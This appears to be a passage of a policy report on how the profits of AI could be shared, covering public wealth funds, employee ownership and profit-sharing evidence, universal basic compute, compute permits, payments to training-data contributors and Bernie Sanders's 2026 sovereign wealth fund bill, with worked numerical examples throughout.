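The accounts spread ownership widely but not equally. If shares earn 5% a year after inflation, a child whose family adds nothing will have about $2,400 at 18, while one whose family adds the full $5,000 every year will have over $140,000. The philanthropists Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 each for 25 million children, most of them too old to get the government's $1,000, but this narrows the gap only slightly.

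Parents also have to sign up for the government's money, and some will not. In a randomised trial in Oklahoma that began in 2007, researchers arranged for about 1,350 newborns to get a college savings account with $1,000 in it automatically, and almost all of them had one. In the comparison group, where parents had to open the account themselves, only a few percent did. The US scheme is easier to join and offers free money, so the gap should be smaller, but automatic accounts would reach more poor children.

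Trump Accounts give children a stake in AI. Seven large technology companies make up roughly a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*), so about $330 of a child's $1,000 may go into those seven. But an index fund cannot buy shares in a private AI company, so the children miss any growth before the company goes public.

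### How AI differs from oil

Supporters of a public AI fund often point to the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, but a state usually owns the oil under its land or sea before any company drills for it. If a barrel sells for $80 and costs $20 to produce, including a normal return for the company, the other $60 is economic rent. The state can take most of that rent and the company will still want to drill, because the oil cannot move to a country with lower taxes.

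Private investors funded most of today's AI companies, which can build their next research centre or data centre in another country. A finished data centre cannot move, but its chips lose value quickly, so if a government took too much, the company would soon build elsewhere. How much rent a government could collect is also unclear. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit while spending vast sums on computing. A Norwegian-style tax, which lets companies deduct what they invest, would collect little from such companies for now.

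Shares avoid that delay because their price already reflects expected profits, but a fund needs cash to pay citizens. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies pay tiny dividends because they reinvest their profits, so a fund could pay citizens only by selling its shares. It would then lose the votes meant to give the public influence. Cameron concludes that a government cannot keep using its shares both to pay people and to control companies.

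This conflict is real, but it develops slowly. Suppose a fund owns 50% of a company that pays no dividends, and it sells 5% of its remaining shares every year. After ten years it still owns 30% of the company. If the share price rises by 8% a year, that stake is worth 29% more than the original. If the price does not rise at all, the stake has lost 40% of its value. The fund can pay people for a long time if AI companies do well, but it gradually loses influence, and it should not promise a fixed percentage. Even Norway's fund, with far more varied investments, earned only about 2% of its value in dividends, interest and rent in 2025.

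A government also has to acquire the shares. Norway and Alaska saved money they already had, but economists quoted by Zuckerman warn that the United States would have to borrow because it runs a deficit. If it borrowed $100 billion at 4% to buy shares that return 7%, it would earn $3 billion a year, but if the shares fell 35%, it would lose $35 billion and still owe the full $100 billion. Taking shares as a tax, as Bernie Sanders proposes, avoids the debt. But investors would pay less for companies if they expected the government to take half the shares, so the stake would probably be worth less than today's prices imply.

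Supporters reply that governments paid for much of the research behind AI. They also make the argument, which Furendal considered, that AI was trained on everyone's text and images. Zuckerman reports that Sanders uses this second argument for his bill. It is a good reason for the public to get something back, but it doesn't establish how much, or from which company. Much of the training data also came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing from an American fund.

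*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower exchange, in which a company that receives a major public research grant, public computing or a government contract would give 1% to 5% of its shares to a public fund. This resembles an oil licence more than a general claim on AI companies does, because the company knows the price in advance and can refuse. The proposal would not cover companies that need no public help, and a stake of a few percent would pay most people very little. The paper also cites Alaska as a model of a permanent citizens' dividend, although the state's politicians have paid less than its formula sets since 2016.

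## Worker ownership and profit sharing

Public funds and citizens' shares divide profits among everyone in a country. A stake reserved for a company's workers can be worth far more to each of them and give them more say in how the company treats them, but it also ties their savings to their jobs.

### How the main arrangements work

In an employee stock ownership plan, a company puts its own shares, or cash to buy them, into a trust. The trust can also borrow money to buy out an owner, and the company then repays the loan from its profits. Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* that workers generally pay nothing for their shares, that US law requires the plan to include all full-time staff, and that employees gain a right to their shares after a set time with the company. A trustee casts most of the votes. At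 a private company, employees vote only on a few big decisions, such as a merger.

Private shares have no market price, so an outside valuer sets one. The company usually buys the shares back when a worker leaves. If the valuer sets the price too high when the trust first buys shares, the owner who sells them gains at the workers' expense. The ESOP Association, which lobbies for employee stock ownership plans, announced in October 2026 that President Trump had signed a law meant to make valuations more dependable.

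A worker cooperative gives its members more control than profit sharing, which gives workers money but no votes, or board seats, which give them votes but no money. Each member buys a membership share and has one vote, and together the members elect the board and decide what to do with the profit.

| Arrangement | Income for workers | Control for workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee stock ownership plan (US) | The value of their shares, usually when they leave or retire | Little, since a trustee casts most votes |
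| Worker cooperative | Part of the profit | One vote each |
| Mandatory profit sharing (France) | Part of any profit above a set level, every year | None |
| Board seats (Germany) | None directly | A third to a half of the seats |

### How much American workers own

Employee stock ownership plans covered about 11 million current employees in 2023 and held $2.06 trillion, according to *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) from the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), a research and membership group. Only $398 billion of that was in their employers' shares, so the total overstates how much workers own of the companies that employ them. The rest was in other investments, mostly in the retirement plans of large listed companies.

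| Type of company | Current employees covered | Employer's shares held | Part of the plans' assets | Average per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | 2.1 million | $239 billion | 66% | $83,000 |
| Listed | 8.9 million | $159 billion | 9% | $13,000 |

The averages include former employees who still have accounts. Four in five covered employees work for listed companies. Employees own only 2% to 3% of these companies' shares on average (Kurtulus and colleagues), which is too little to give them much influence.

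Participation in employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) has grown slowly, by 8% in ten years, according to the US Department of Labor. The number of worker cooperatives rose from 323 in 2014 to 820 in 2024, according to PLANSPONSOR's *ESOPs Gained More than 1M Participants in a Decade, per DOL*, but most are very small. Private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them, have recently begun giving shares to all staff at some of the companies they own. *The Management Practices That Make Employee Ownership Pay Off* (Rouen and Weiss, 2026) reports that such schemes have paid $1.3 billion to 41,000 employees below executive level since 2022, an average of about $32,000 each.

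### Whether owners work harder

Supporters often say that worker ownership pays for itself because people work harder for a company they own. The usual objection is that each worker receives too little of the gain from their own effort. In a firm with 1,000 equal owners, someone who earns the firm an extra $1,000 gets $1 of it. But according to IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance?*, colleagues with a shared stake often monitor one another, which seems to overcome much of this problem.

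On average, the link between employee ownership and company performance is positive but tiny. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee ownership and firm performance*, combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all firms were employee-owned, a correlation of that size would mean that the typical employee-owned firm performed better than about 53% of other firms. In a simple comparison, employee-owned firms performed 35% better, but this figure ignores differences such as firm size, and O'Boyle and colleagues advise caution about it.

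Kurtulus and colleagues found a bigger effect with much better data. They used confidential census records to compare 6,200 American factories owned by companies with employee stock ownership plans with 37,800 owned by companies without them. Adopting a plan between 2010 and 2015 was associated with 5.6% to 6.7% more output per hour, after adjusting for equipment, materials, workforce size and management practices. In factories that also paid group bonuses, the increase was 13%.

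They also report that an extra $100,000 of plan assets per employee is associated with about 26% higher productivity. This link is harder to interpret because productive companies have valuable shares, so it would appear even if ownership had no effect on anyone's work. Suppose a plan owns half of a company with 100 employees, and a successful new product raises the company's value from $20 million to $40 million. Plan assets per employee rise from $100,000 to $200,000, although the plan still owns half the company.

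An earlier study, *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet, 2014), concluded that plans with less than 5% of a company's shares raised both productivity and pay, as long as the workforce wasn't too large. Plans with more than 5% had little effect on average. Companies had often set up these larger plans for other reasons, such as saving cash by paying staff in shares instead of wages, or blocking a takeover by giving shares to employees who were likely to oppose it.

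All these studies share a weakness because the companies chose employee ownership. A firm needs steady profits to repay a loan for its own shares, so healthy firms can adopt a plan more easily. Owners who expect their staff to respond well are also more likely to try it. Other firms may adopt a plan because they are short of cash, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Researchers can adjust for what they can measure, such as size and industry, but not for how well managers and staff get on.

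### When French law made firms share profits

A law that forces some firms to share profits avoids this problem. France has had one since 1967. It applies to "excess profit", which is net income above 5% of shareholders' equity (roughly, the money shareholders have put into the company and left there). Workers receive half of the excess profit, multiplied by the fraction of the firm's value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) that it spends on wages.

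Suppose a firm has 300 employees, value added of €30 million, wages of €18 million, equity of €20 million and net income of €3.5 million. The first €1 million of income is exempt, so the excess profit is €2.5 million. Wages are 60% of value added, and workers get half that percentage of the excess profit, or 30%. That is €750,000, an average of €2,500 each.

The law at first applied only to firms with more than 100 employees, but in 1991 the threshold fell to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) compares firms with 55 to 85 employees, most of which had to start sharing profits that year, with firms of 35 to 45, which stayed exempt, and firms of 120 to 300, which were already sharing profits. All three groups had followed similar trends before the reform. The paper excludes firms very close to a threshold, because their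 owners could avoid the law by limiting hiring.

Profit sharing raised workers' share of value added by 1.8 percentage points at firms with excess profits. Owners bore 77% of the cost, and the state bore the rest through lower corporate tax revenue. The average worker's total pay rose by about 3.5%, with no offsetting fall in basic wages. Lower-skilled workers got nearly all of the gain. Managers and engineers also received profit shares, but lower basic pay offset them.

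Nimier-David and colleagues found no change in productivity, and for several measures they could rule out an effect of more than 1% in either direction. They also found little or no harm to investment. Owners still disliked the law. Before the reform, there were 22% more firms with 95 to 99 employees than expected, and the excess disappeared once the reform moved the threshold.

The French result makes it more likely that some of the American productivity gain reflects differences between firms that adopt plans and firms that don't. But the plans may have caused some of the gain. Employees might respond better to a scheme their employer chose than to one the government imposed, and $83,000 in shares is a stronger incentive than the €1,499 that the average French recipient got in 2019. The case for profit sharing doesn't depend on a productivity gain, because in France it gave lower-paid workers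 money that their employers had not been paying them as wages, with little harm to the economy.

Profit sharing spreads the gains unevenly, however. Workers at unprofitable firms get nothing, and the same firms tend to be profitable year after year. The exemption for a normal return also seems to matter. Nimier-David and colleagues cite a study that found larger falls in investment and productivity in Peru, where a similar law covers all profit.

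### What board seats change

German workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half at larger ones, where shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote. The supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the top managers. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with this kind of power would consume the firm's assets, and that investors would stop supplying money.

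*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested this with another legal cut-off. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers, whatever their size, while younger ones had to do so only if they grew past 500 employees. Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than about 4%. Companies with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger, although *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes the difference in capital intensity as slight.

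Results from Finland are a little more favourable. A 1991 law gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and wages rose slightly while productivity rose more. A 2025 study of large French firms found effects like those in Germany and Finland, even though French labour relations are much more hostile.

French owners kept their workforces small to avoid sharing profits, but firms do not seem to do the same to avoid giving workers board seats. This suggests that owners give up little when they accept worker directors, probably because shareholders can still outvote them. A minority of board seats is therefore unlikely to get workers much more of the gains from AI.

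Works councils may matter more to how a company introduces AI. Workers at any German workplace with at least five employees can elect one, and it has a formal role in decisions on working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures. Such rights need not deter companies from adopting new technology. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives made more use of advanced technology, though this is only a correlation.

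### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

Averages don't show what happens to worker-owners when their company fails. The Spanish federation Mondragon employs about 70,000 people in some 80 cooperatives. New members pay in around €15,000, often over several years, and their share of later profits goes into a personal account that they can withdraw when they leave or retire.

Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made household appliances, was the federation's oldest industrial cooperative. Demand collapsed after the Spanish housing crash, and by 2013 Fagor owed more than €800 million. The other cooperatives had already put in about €300 million and refused to provide another €170 million. Fagor went bankrupt that autumn, and its members lost their jobs and their capital at the same time.

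Mondragon softened the loss for most of Fagor's roughly 1,900 members by finding them jobs in other cooperatives or arranging early retirement. Thousands of Fagor's employees, including those at its factories in France and Poland, were not members and had no such protection. The federation works as insurance because its cooperatives are in many industries, but that insurance depends on the strong cooperatives staying. In December 2022 the members of two of the most successful, Orona and Ulma, voted to leave.

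### Drivers as owners

A platform cooperative is an online platform that belongs to its workers or users. The Drivers Cooperative started a ride service in New York in 2021 and kept 15% of each fare, well below Uber's usual cut. Thousands of drivers joined, but the cooperative struggled to attract passengers to its app and came to rely heavily on contracts to take patients to medical appointments.

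A smaller commission raises drivers' earnings only if they stay about as busy. Suppose fares come to $50 for each hour with a passenger. A driver who has a passenger 60% of the time earns $22.50 an hour if Uber keeps 25%, and $25.50 if the cooperative keeps 15%. If the cooperative can keep her busy only half the time, she earns $21.25, less than with Uber. The cooperative had far less money than Uber to spend on attracting passengers.

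Uber and Lyft offered some drivers a small stake when they went public in 2019. Uber paid about $300 million to more than 1.1 million drivers worldwide, an average of roughly $270, and drivers in the United States could spend the money on shares at the offering price. Those with 20,000 trips received $10,000. At two trips an hour, someone who drove 15 hours a week, as the median American driver did, would have needed almost 13 years to reach 20,000 trips, and Uber was only ten years old. Lyft's similar scheme also paid $10,000 for 20,000 rides.

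A driver who put $10,000 into Lyft shares at $72 held shares worth about $1,250 by the spring of 2023. A driver who put the same amount into Uber shares at $45 had doubled the money by the summer of 2025, though both did the same work and took the same kind of risk. One-off awards like these also left out everyone who started driving afterwards.

### Owning the firm that uses AI

Worker ownership could help most where AI makes people more productive without raising their pay much, as seems to have happened in Denmark. Suppose AI saves a firm $1,600 a year per worker after any raises. If that became profit and the workers owned 30% of the firm, each would gain an average of about $480 a year through their shares.

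But staff share in the saving only if it becomes profit and stays with the employer. Where rivals have the same tools, much of it will go to customers instead. The AI supplier can also take some of it by raising prices. An increase of $1,000 per worker would cut the staff's gain from $480 to about $180. To get any of that money back, the staff would need shares in the supplier as well as in their employer.

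The French formula would give workers a shrinking share of the profit as AI replaced them. If AI took over the work of 200 of the 300 employees in the earlier example at almost no cost, with sales unchanged, wages would fall by €12 million and net income would rise by €9 million after a 25% tax. Excess profit would rise from €2.5 million to €11.5 million, but wages would be only 20% of value added, so the workers' share of the excess would fall from 30% to 10%. The 100 remaining workers would get an average of €11,500 each, and the 200 who lost their jobs would get nothing. A firm that shrank below 50 employees could stop sharing profits altogether.

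American plans are somewhat better for people who leave, because workers keep the shares they have already earned. A private company has to buy those shares back. If it laid off 100 people with $83,000 in shares each, it would owe them $8.3 million, though it can usually spread the payments over several years. Those workers would not share in whatever the company later earned from the AI that replaced them.

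### Risk to jobs and savings together

Korinek and Lockwood argue that shares can serve as insurance because returns should rise if AI causes wages to fall. Shares in an employer provide that insurance only in some cases. If a translation agency replaces half its translators with AI and prospers, those who keep their shares get some compensation. If an AI company takes the agency's clients, the translators lose their jobs and their shares become worthless when they most need the money. A broad fund that also held shares in the AI company would pay out in both cases.

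For this reason, employer shares are safest when they come on top of ordinary pay and a diversified pension. IZA World of Labor finds that they usually do, and that employee-owned companies lay off fewer people in recessions. But Burdin and Garcia-Louzao's *Employee-Owned Firms and the Careers of Young Workers* finds that people in Spain whose first job was in an employee-owned firm had 8% lower daily wages over their first 15 years of work, apparently because they changed jobs differently and their pay rose less with experience. Some may have been content with lower wages. IZA's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans Boost Job Satisfaction in U.S. Manufacturing Sector* reports higher job satisfaction at U.S. manufacturers with ownership plans, based on nearly 200,000 online reviews.

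### Whether employee-owned firms adopt AI

Worker-owners might resist AI because it threatens their jobs, or welcome it because they share the profit. No study seems to have compared how employee-owned and conventional firms use generative AI or divide the gains from it. Adrianto and Ben-Ner's *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology* comes closest, and covers American manufacturers from 2010 to 2022. The study counted a plant as using AI if its job advertisements mentioned skills such as machine learning.

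By the end of 2022, 2.35% of plants with an employee stock ownership plan used AI by this measure, compared with 0.54% of other plants. Much of that gap reflects the kinds of companies that have plans. Once Adrianto and Ben-Ner controlled for whether the company was listed and whether the plant already used robots, the difference in AI use was no longer statistically significant, though the difference in robot use was. In a separate comparison, plants became slightly more likely to adopt AI after their company introduced a plan.

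The measure may favour employee-owned plants because they posted an average of 124 job advertisements each, compared with 30 for conventional plants, and so had more chances to mention AI. The researchers adjusted for this only partly, by using the number posted in a plant's first year. They also found that employee-owned plants advertised more jobs after adopting AI than conventional ones did, but advertisements don't show how many people were hired, and the researchers had employment figures for only 40 of the employee-owned plants that adopted AI. Still, the results give no sign that worker-owners hold back automation.

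### Shares in AI companies

Employees of the leading AI developers own shares in them, and some have become very rich. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Divided equally among all American adults, the $6.6 billion would come to about $25 each. OpenAI employed only a few thousand people, and the contractors who label data for AI models generally get no shares.

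American Compass' *Don't Rage Against the Machines, Own Them* recounts the economist Richard Freeman's 2015 argument that people need a substantial stake in the machines that compete with them for work. An employer's share plan can provide that stake only to people who have an employer, and only if that employer profits from the machines. About four in ten American adults have no paid job at any given time. Joseph Blasi, who has spent decades studying and promoting employee ownership, now also wants as many citizens as possible to have a stake in AI companies. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi* (2026), he says this would give workers displaced by AI a share of the profits, though it would not prevent their displacement.

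## Giving people compute

People don't need an employer to receive a share of compute, so it could reach those whom employee ownership leaves out. In 2024, Sam Altman suggested that people could use, resell or donate a share of a future model's compute, but TechSpot noted that he gave no further details. A year earlier, *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (Zhu, 2023) had proposed a narrower form of free computing that people could use only for AI research and development.

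Altman has described several ways of sharing AI's gains. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed taxing companies and land and distributing some of the wealth. Fortune reported in March 2026 that he expected companies to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity. Buying from a utility gives customers access but no ownership. On 30 April he told the chief executive of *The Atlantic* that he believed in basic income less than he once had, according to Asia Business Daily. He now favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted by Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

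"Universal basic compute" could mean any of these:

- **A service quota.** Each person may use an AI model up to some limit, such as 200 long tasks a month.
- **A resalable claim on capacity.** Each person gets computing time, either a set number of hours on a chip or a set percentage of all the capacity there is, and can sell it.
- **Part-ownership of data centres.** Each person gets part of what the data centres earn after paying for power, staff and new chips.

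Altman's 2024 idea is closest to the resalable claim. Only part-ownership gives people a claim on profits.

### What an allotment would be worth

A service quota fixed at today's level of performance would soon have almost no resale value. Suppose it provides what a $20 monthly subscription buys now, worth $240 a year. If the cost of that performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI's researchers estimate, anyone could buy a year of the same service for about $18 after one year and $1.40 after two. Even if the cost fell only fivefold a year, the quota would be worth $48 after one year and $9.60 after two.

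The quota can remain just as useful over time. If it covers a year of mathematics tutoring today, it will still cover that in two years. A freelance designer might find it less useful once her competitors have better models, but a quota that always covered the newest model would cost much more to provide.

A fixed number of chip-hours should hold its value better than a fixed service quota, because much of the fall in the cost of AI comes from better models and software. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) calls compute the main bottleneck in meeting demand and reports that leading AI companies are paying ever higher prices for it. Someone with a right to chip-hours could have gained from that shortage while a fixed service quota lost value. But a claim on particular chips would lose value as the chips aged.

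The value of a fixed percentage of capacity depends on how much customers spend on compute. Suppose they spend $100 billion a year, and a law reserves 10% of capacity for 250 million adults. Each adult's allotment is worth $40 a year. If the price of compute then halves and customers buy five times as much, they spend $250 billion and each allotment is worth $100. If they buy only 50% more, each allotment is worth $30. A percentage would be most valuable if compute became the scarce input, as some models of full automation predict.

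Owning 10% of the data centres would pay less at first than a free claim on 10% of their capacity. If power, staff and replacement chips use up 80% of revenue, each adult's ownership stake earns $8 a year, compared with $40 from the free claim. With the free claim, someone else has to pay those costs, probably taxpayers or the data centres' other customers.

### Who would buy it and who would sell

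The most likely buyers are businesses that run large amounts of AI, or the AI companies themselves. But one person's allotment would be hard to sell directly. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) describes a market where almost every sale is negotiated separately. Buyers care which chips they get and when, and unused hours are lost. Brokers would probably have to combine thousands of allotments and keep part of the price. Auctions that let buyers bid for combinations of chips and hours could make resale easier.

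Many poor people would probably sell their compute. Altman helped fund an experiment that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Recipients spent the larger payments mostly on food, housing, transport and other basic needs, Asia Business Daily reports. People with the same needs would have good reason to sell compute for cash. In the March 2026 survey of American AI users, half would have given up all their AI tools for about $11 a month, so many of them would presumably sell an extra allotment for less.

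Selling this month's compute does little lasting harm, because another allotment arrives next month. But someone short of money might sell years of future allotments for a small sum today, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers. A government could prevent this by allowing people to sell only the current month's compute. If most people sold their compute each month, the scheme would amount to a basic income that rose and fell with the price of compute, minus brokers' fees.

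### When compute is better than cash

For the same public cost, cash is usually more useful than compute, because people can spend it on anything and do not need a broker. Weeks also warns that credits from private companies could make people dependent on those companies.

A quota is better when AI becomes scarce or expensive. If the price of a subscription doubles, $240 buys only six months, while a quota still covers the year. Asia Business Daily reports that Altman's proposal came from a similar concern, that the rich would get even more AI if access became limited and costly. A guaranteed quota could also protect people's ability to carry out projects without a dominant company's permission, but only if its supplier could not change the terms.

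Falling prices make a permanent quota of compute less attractive. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, a government with $240 to spend per person could then provide the original service for about $18 and give each person the other $222 in cash.

### Public computing in 2026

Governments already give away or subsidise compute, but mainly for researchers and companies. The European and Indian figures in the table are from 2025.

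| Programme | Who gets capacity | Price | Scale | Public claim on what users make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Researchers and educators with approved projects | Free | Time on government and company machines | No shares |
| CalCompute (California) | Planned for researchers, start-ups and community groups | Not set by the law | Plan due by January 2027 | Not set by the law |
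| AI Factories (EU) | Researchers, start-ups and other firms | Free for many research and small-business projects | About 24,000 chips in the largest machine | Generally none |
| IndiaAI Mission | Researchers, students, start-ups and public bodies | About 65 rupees (under $1) per chip-hour | More than 38,000 chips | Possible shares in some model developers |

The American programme is expanding. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, created an operations centre for it at the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin (Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). In August the foundation had announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs (NSF). It will start with ten hubs, according to Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research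 Infrastructure*, which would mean about $10 million each if they split the money equally.

These sums are tiny compared with private investment. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. That is more than $100 million every three hours. Elon Musk's company xAI had over 200,000 chips at a single site that year, more than five times as many as India's whole programme. Divided among all American adults, the $100 million for hubs would come to less than 40 cents each. But free time on a large machine can determine whether a university laboratory can run an experiment.

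California's plan has taken longer. CalCompute was part of a 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill's sponsors moved CalCompute into a new bill, SB 53 (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*), which Newsom signed in September 2025. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the company now recommends something similar under the name "Right to AI", though he allows that it may have objected to the bill's details or to a state making the rules.

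The European Union shares supercomputers that its member countries own together. A 2024 amendment to its rules created the AI Factories, which offer some of that capacity for training AI (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). India relies more on privately owned chips and pays part of the price when approved users rent them.

Outside India, the public's return comes mostly through research, new products and ordinary taxes. A European start-up that trains a successful model on free public machines can keep the profit. Syed and colleagues propose that companies hand over 1% to 5% of their shares in exchange for public help. A start-up would then keep less of the profit, so it might prefer to rent private chips.

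A researcher given a cash grant of the same value could rent whichever chips were cheapest. Public machines make more sense when private capacity is sold out, or when a government wants some computing that no company controls. Officials then have to choose among the applicants, and *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that public computing is not enough without a sound basis for those decisions.

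### Selling permits to build compute

A state could charge companies for the right to build compute instead of handing compute out. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes governments capping the production of compute and robots. Companies bid for permits to build them and can trade the permits afterwards. Most of the American proceeds go to citizens as a dividend. The group emphasises that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

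Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and will earn $50,000 over its life, after running costs. A company would pay up to $20,000 for a permit to install it. If the state issued so many permits that competition cut the chip's earnings to $30,000, a permit would be worth nothing. The dividend therefore depends on keeping compute scarce, which also makes AI more expensive to use. Higher prices are acceptable under the plan because its main purpose is to slow AI development for safety. In the scenario, the cap limits economic growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 (Rodriguez and Cox).

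Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that, in the scenario, each American adult would receive $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. With about 270 million adults, the first payment would cost $12 trillion, more than a third of current US output, and the second would cost more than twice current world output. Permits could raise such sums only with the explosive growth that the scenario assumes. Adults outside the US and China would at first get an average of $1,200 a year, less than 3% of the American payment.

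Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. Companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because they pay before they build. Growiec and colleagues also say the dividend would rise with income from capital, but that depends on the rules for permits. If each permit lasted forever, revenue would dwindle once construction slowed, even if existing data centres remained very profitable. Permits that expired every few years, or when the chips wore out, would give steadier revenue.

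People would receive this dividend as cash, so permits are mainly a different way to raise the money. A legislature could still cut the payments, as Alaska's has. A country that imports AI would also have few data centres to charge. In Wossnig's simulation, taxes on compute mostly fail to capture the profit that a foreign AI owner collects through licence fees.

Tradable permits need not fund a dividend. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes them to make AI companies use less computing, partly because the cost of compute has pushed academics and smaller companies aside.

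### Equity for the people who supplied the data

Another proposal would give shares to the people whose writing, pictures or code trained AI models. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes a 2021 memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders and recently became public in a lawsuit. The memo suggested treating a trained model like a company in which contributors hold equity in proportion to what they supplied. Dario Amodei took the idea seriously, but no AI company has adopted it. A company that paid for data while its competitors took it for free would have higher costs than they did.

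Working out what each person's data is worth is also hard. The direct method is to retrain the model without one document and measure how much worse it gets, which is impractical for billions of documents. Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, think a fair system is still possible. As RadicalxChange explains it, their method sets the total payment using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of training data. It then divides that total using the proportions of books, code and other material in the training data.

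Suppose this method attributes $3 billion of a model's yearly profit to its training data, and books make up 10% of that data. Two million authors would then share $300 million, an average of $150 each. The method doesn't require tracing each sentence, but it still needs a rule for dividing the money among authors. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that nobody can reliably tell which works influenced a model's answers, so a collecting society would mostly pay large rightsholders that already have deals.

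Existing contracts partly support his concern. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, studied 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, which collect other people's work. The documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. RadicalxChange wants an exemption from competition law so that creators can bargain together, as American farmers have been allowed to since 1922. An exemption would probably raise the total payment, but creators would still need a way to stop publishers and platforms from keeping most of it.

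Cash would suit many contributors better than shares of equal value. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the lawsuit that brought the memo to light. The settlement was for pirated copies, so it does not set a price for training on books. An author who is behind on her rent would rather have $3,000 than shares she cannot sell. Shares make more sense when a company cannot afford to pay in advance. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write the training data from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. It suggests royalties instead, which, like shares, would pay contributors more if the model became very profitable.

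The French AI company Mistral has proposed a cash levy of 1% to 1.5% on AI providers' European revenue to fund the cultural sector, according to the newsletter writer Pascal. On revenue of €10 billion, the levy would raise €100 million to €150 million. That would be enough to give a million creators €100 to €150 each, or all 450 million EU residents about 30 cents each.

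## The ownership and access plans of 2026

The most ambitious American plan for sharing AI's profits would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. A much smaller plan would have OpenAI donate 5% of its shares. Neither had paid anyone by December 2026, but both are specific enough to estimate what people might receive.

### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would tax companies, such as OpenAI, with sales of more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, or advanced robots. A model counts only if its training used at least 10^25 calculations, which excludes small models.

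Companies would pay by issuing new shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. The company's value would stay the same, but an existing shareholder's $100 stake would fall to $50. The government would get half of every class of share, so insiders could not keep control by holding a special class with extra votes, as seven people at Anthropic do.

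The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes this as a one-time tax. That is only partly true, because whenever a company later issued shares, to investors or as staff pay, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days, although break-ups of that size often take a year or more. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the new AI company could not own shares in the other businesses, lend to them or share directors with them.

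A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. With half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal and usually pass one, because some of the other shareholders will not vote. If 80% of the other shares were voted, the commission would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it would not be required to seek high returns. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. This would give the public far more say than a passive fund would, but possibly less money. A director who delayed a profitable but dangerous model would also lower the fund's value.

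### Where the payments would come from

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. Congress would still have to approve the money in its budget, as Alaska's legislature does with its dividend. Congress could spend some or all of the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending people cheques.

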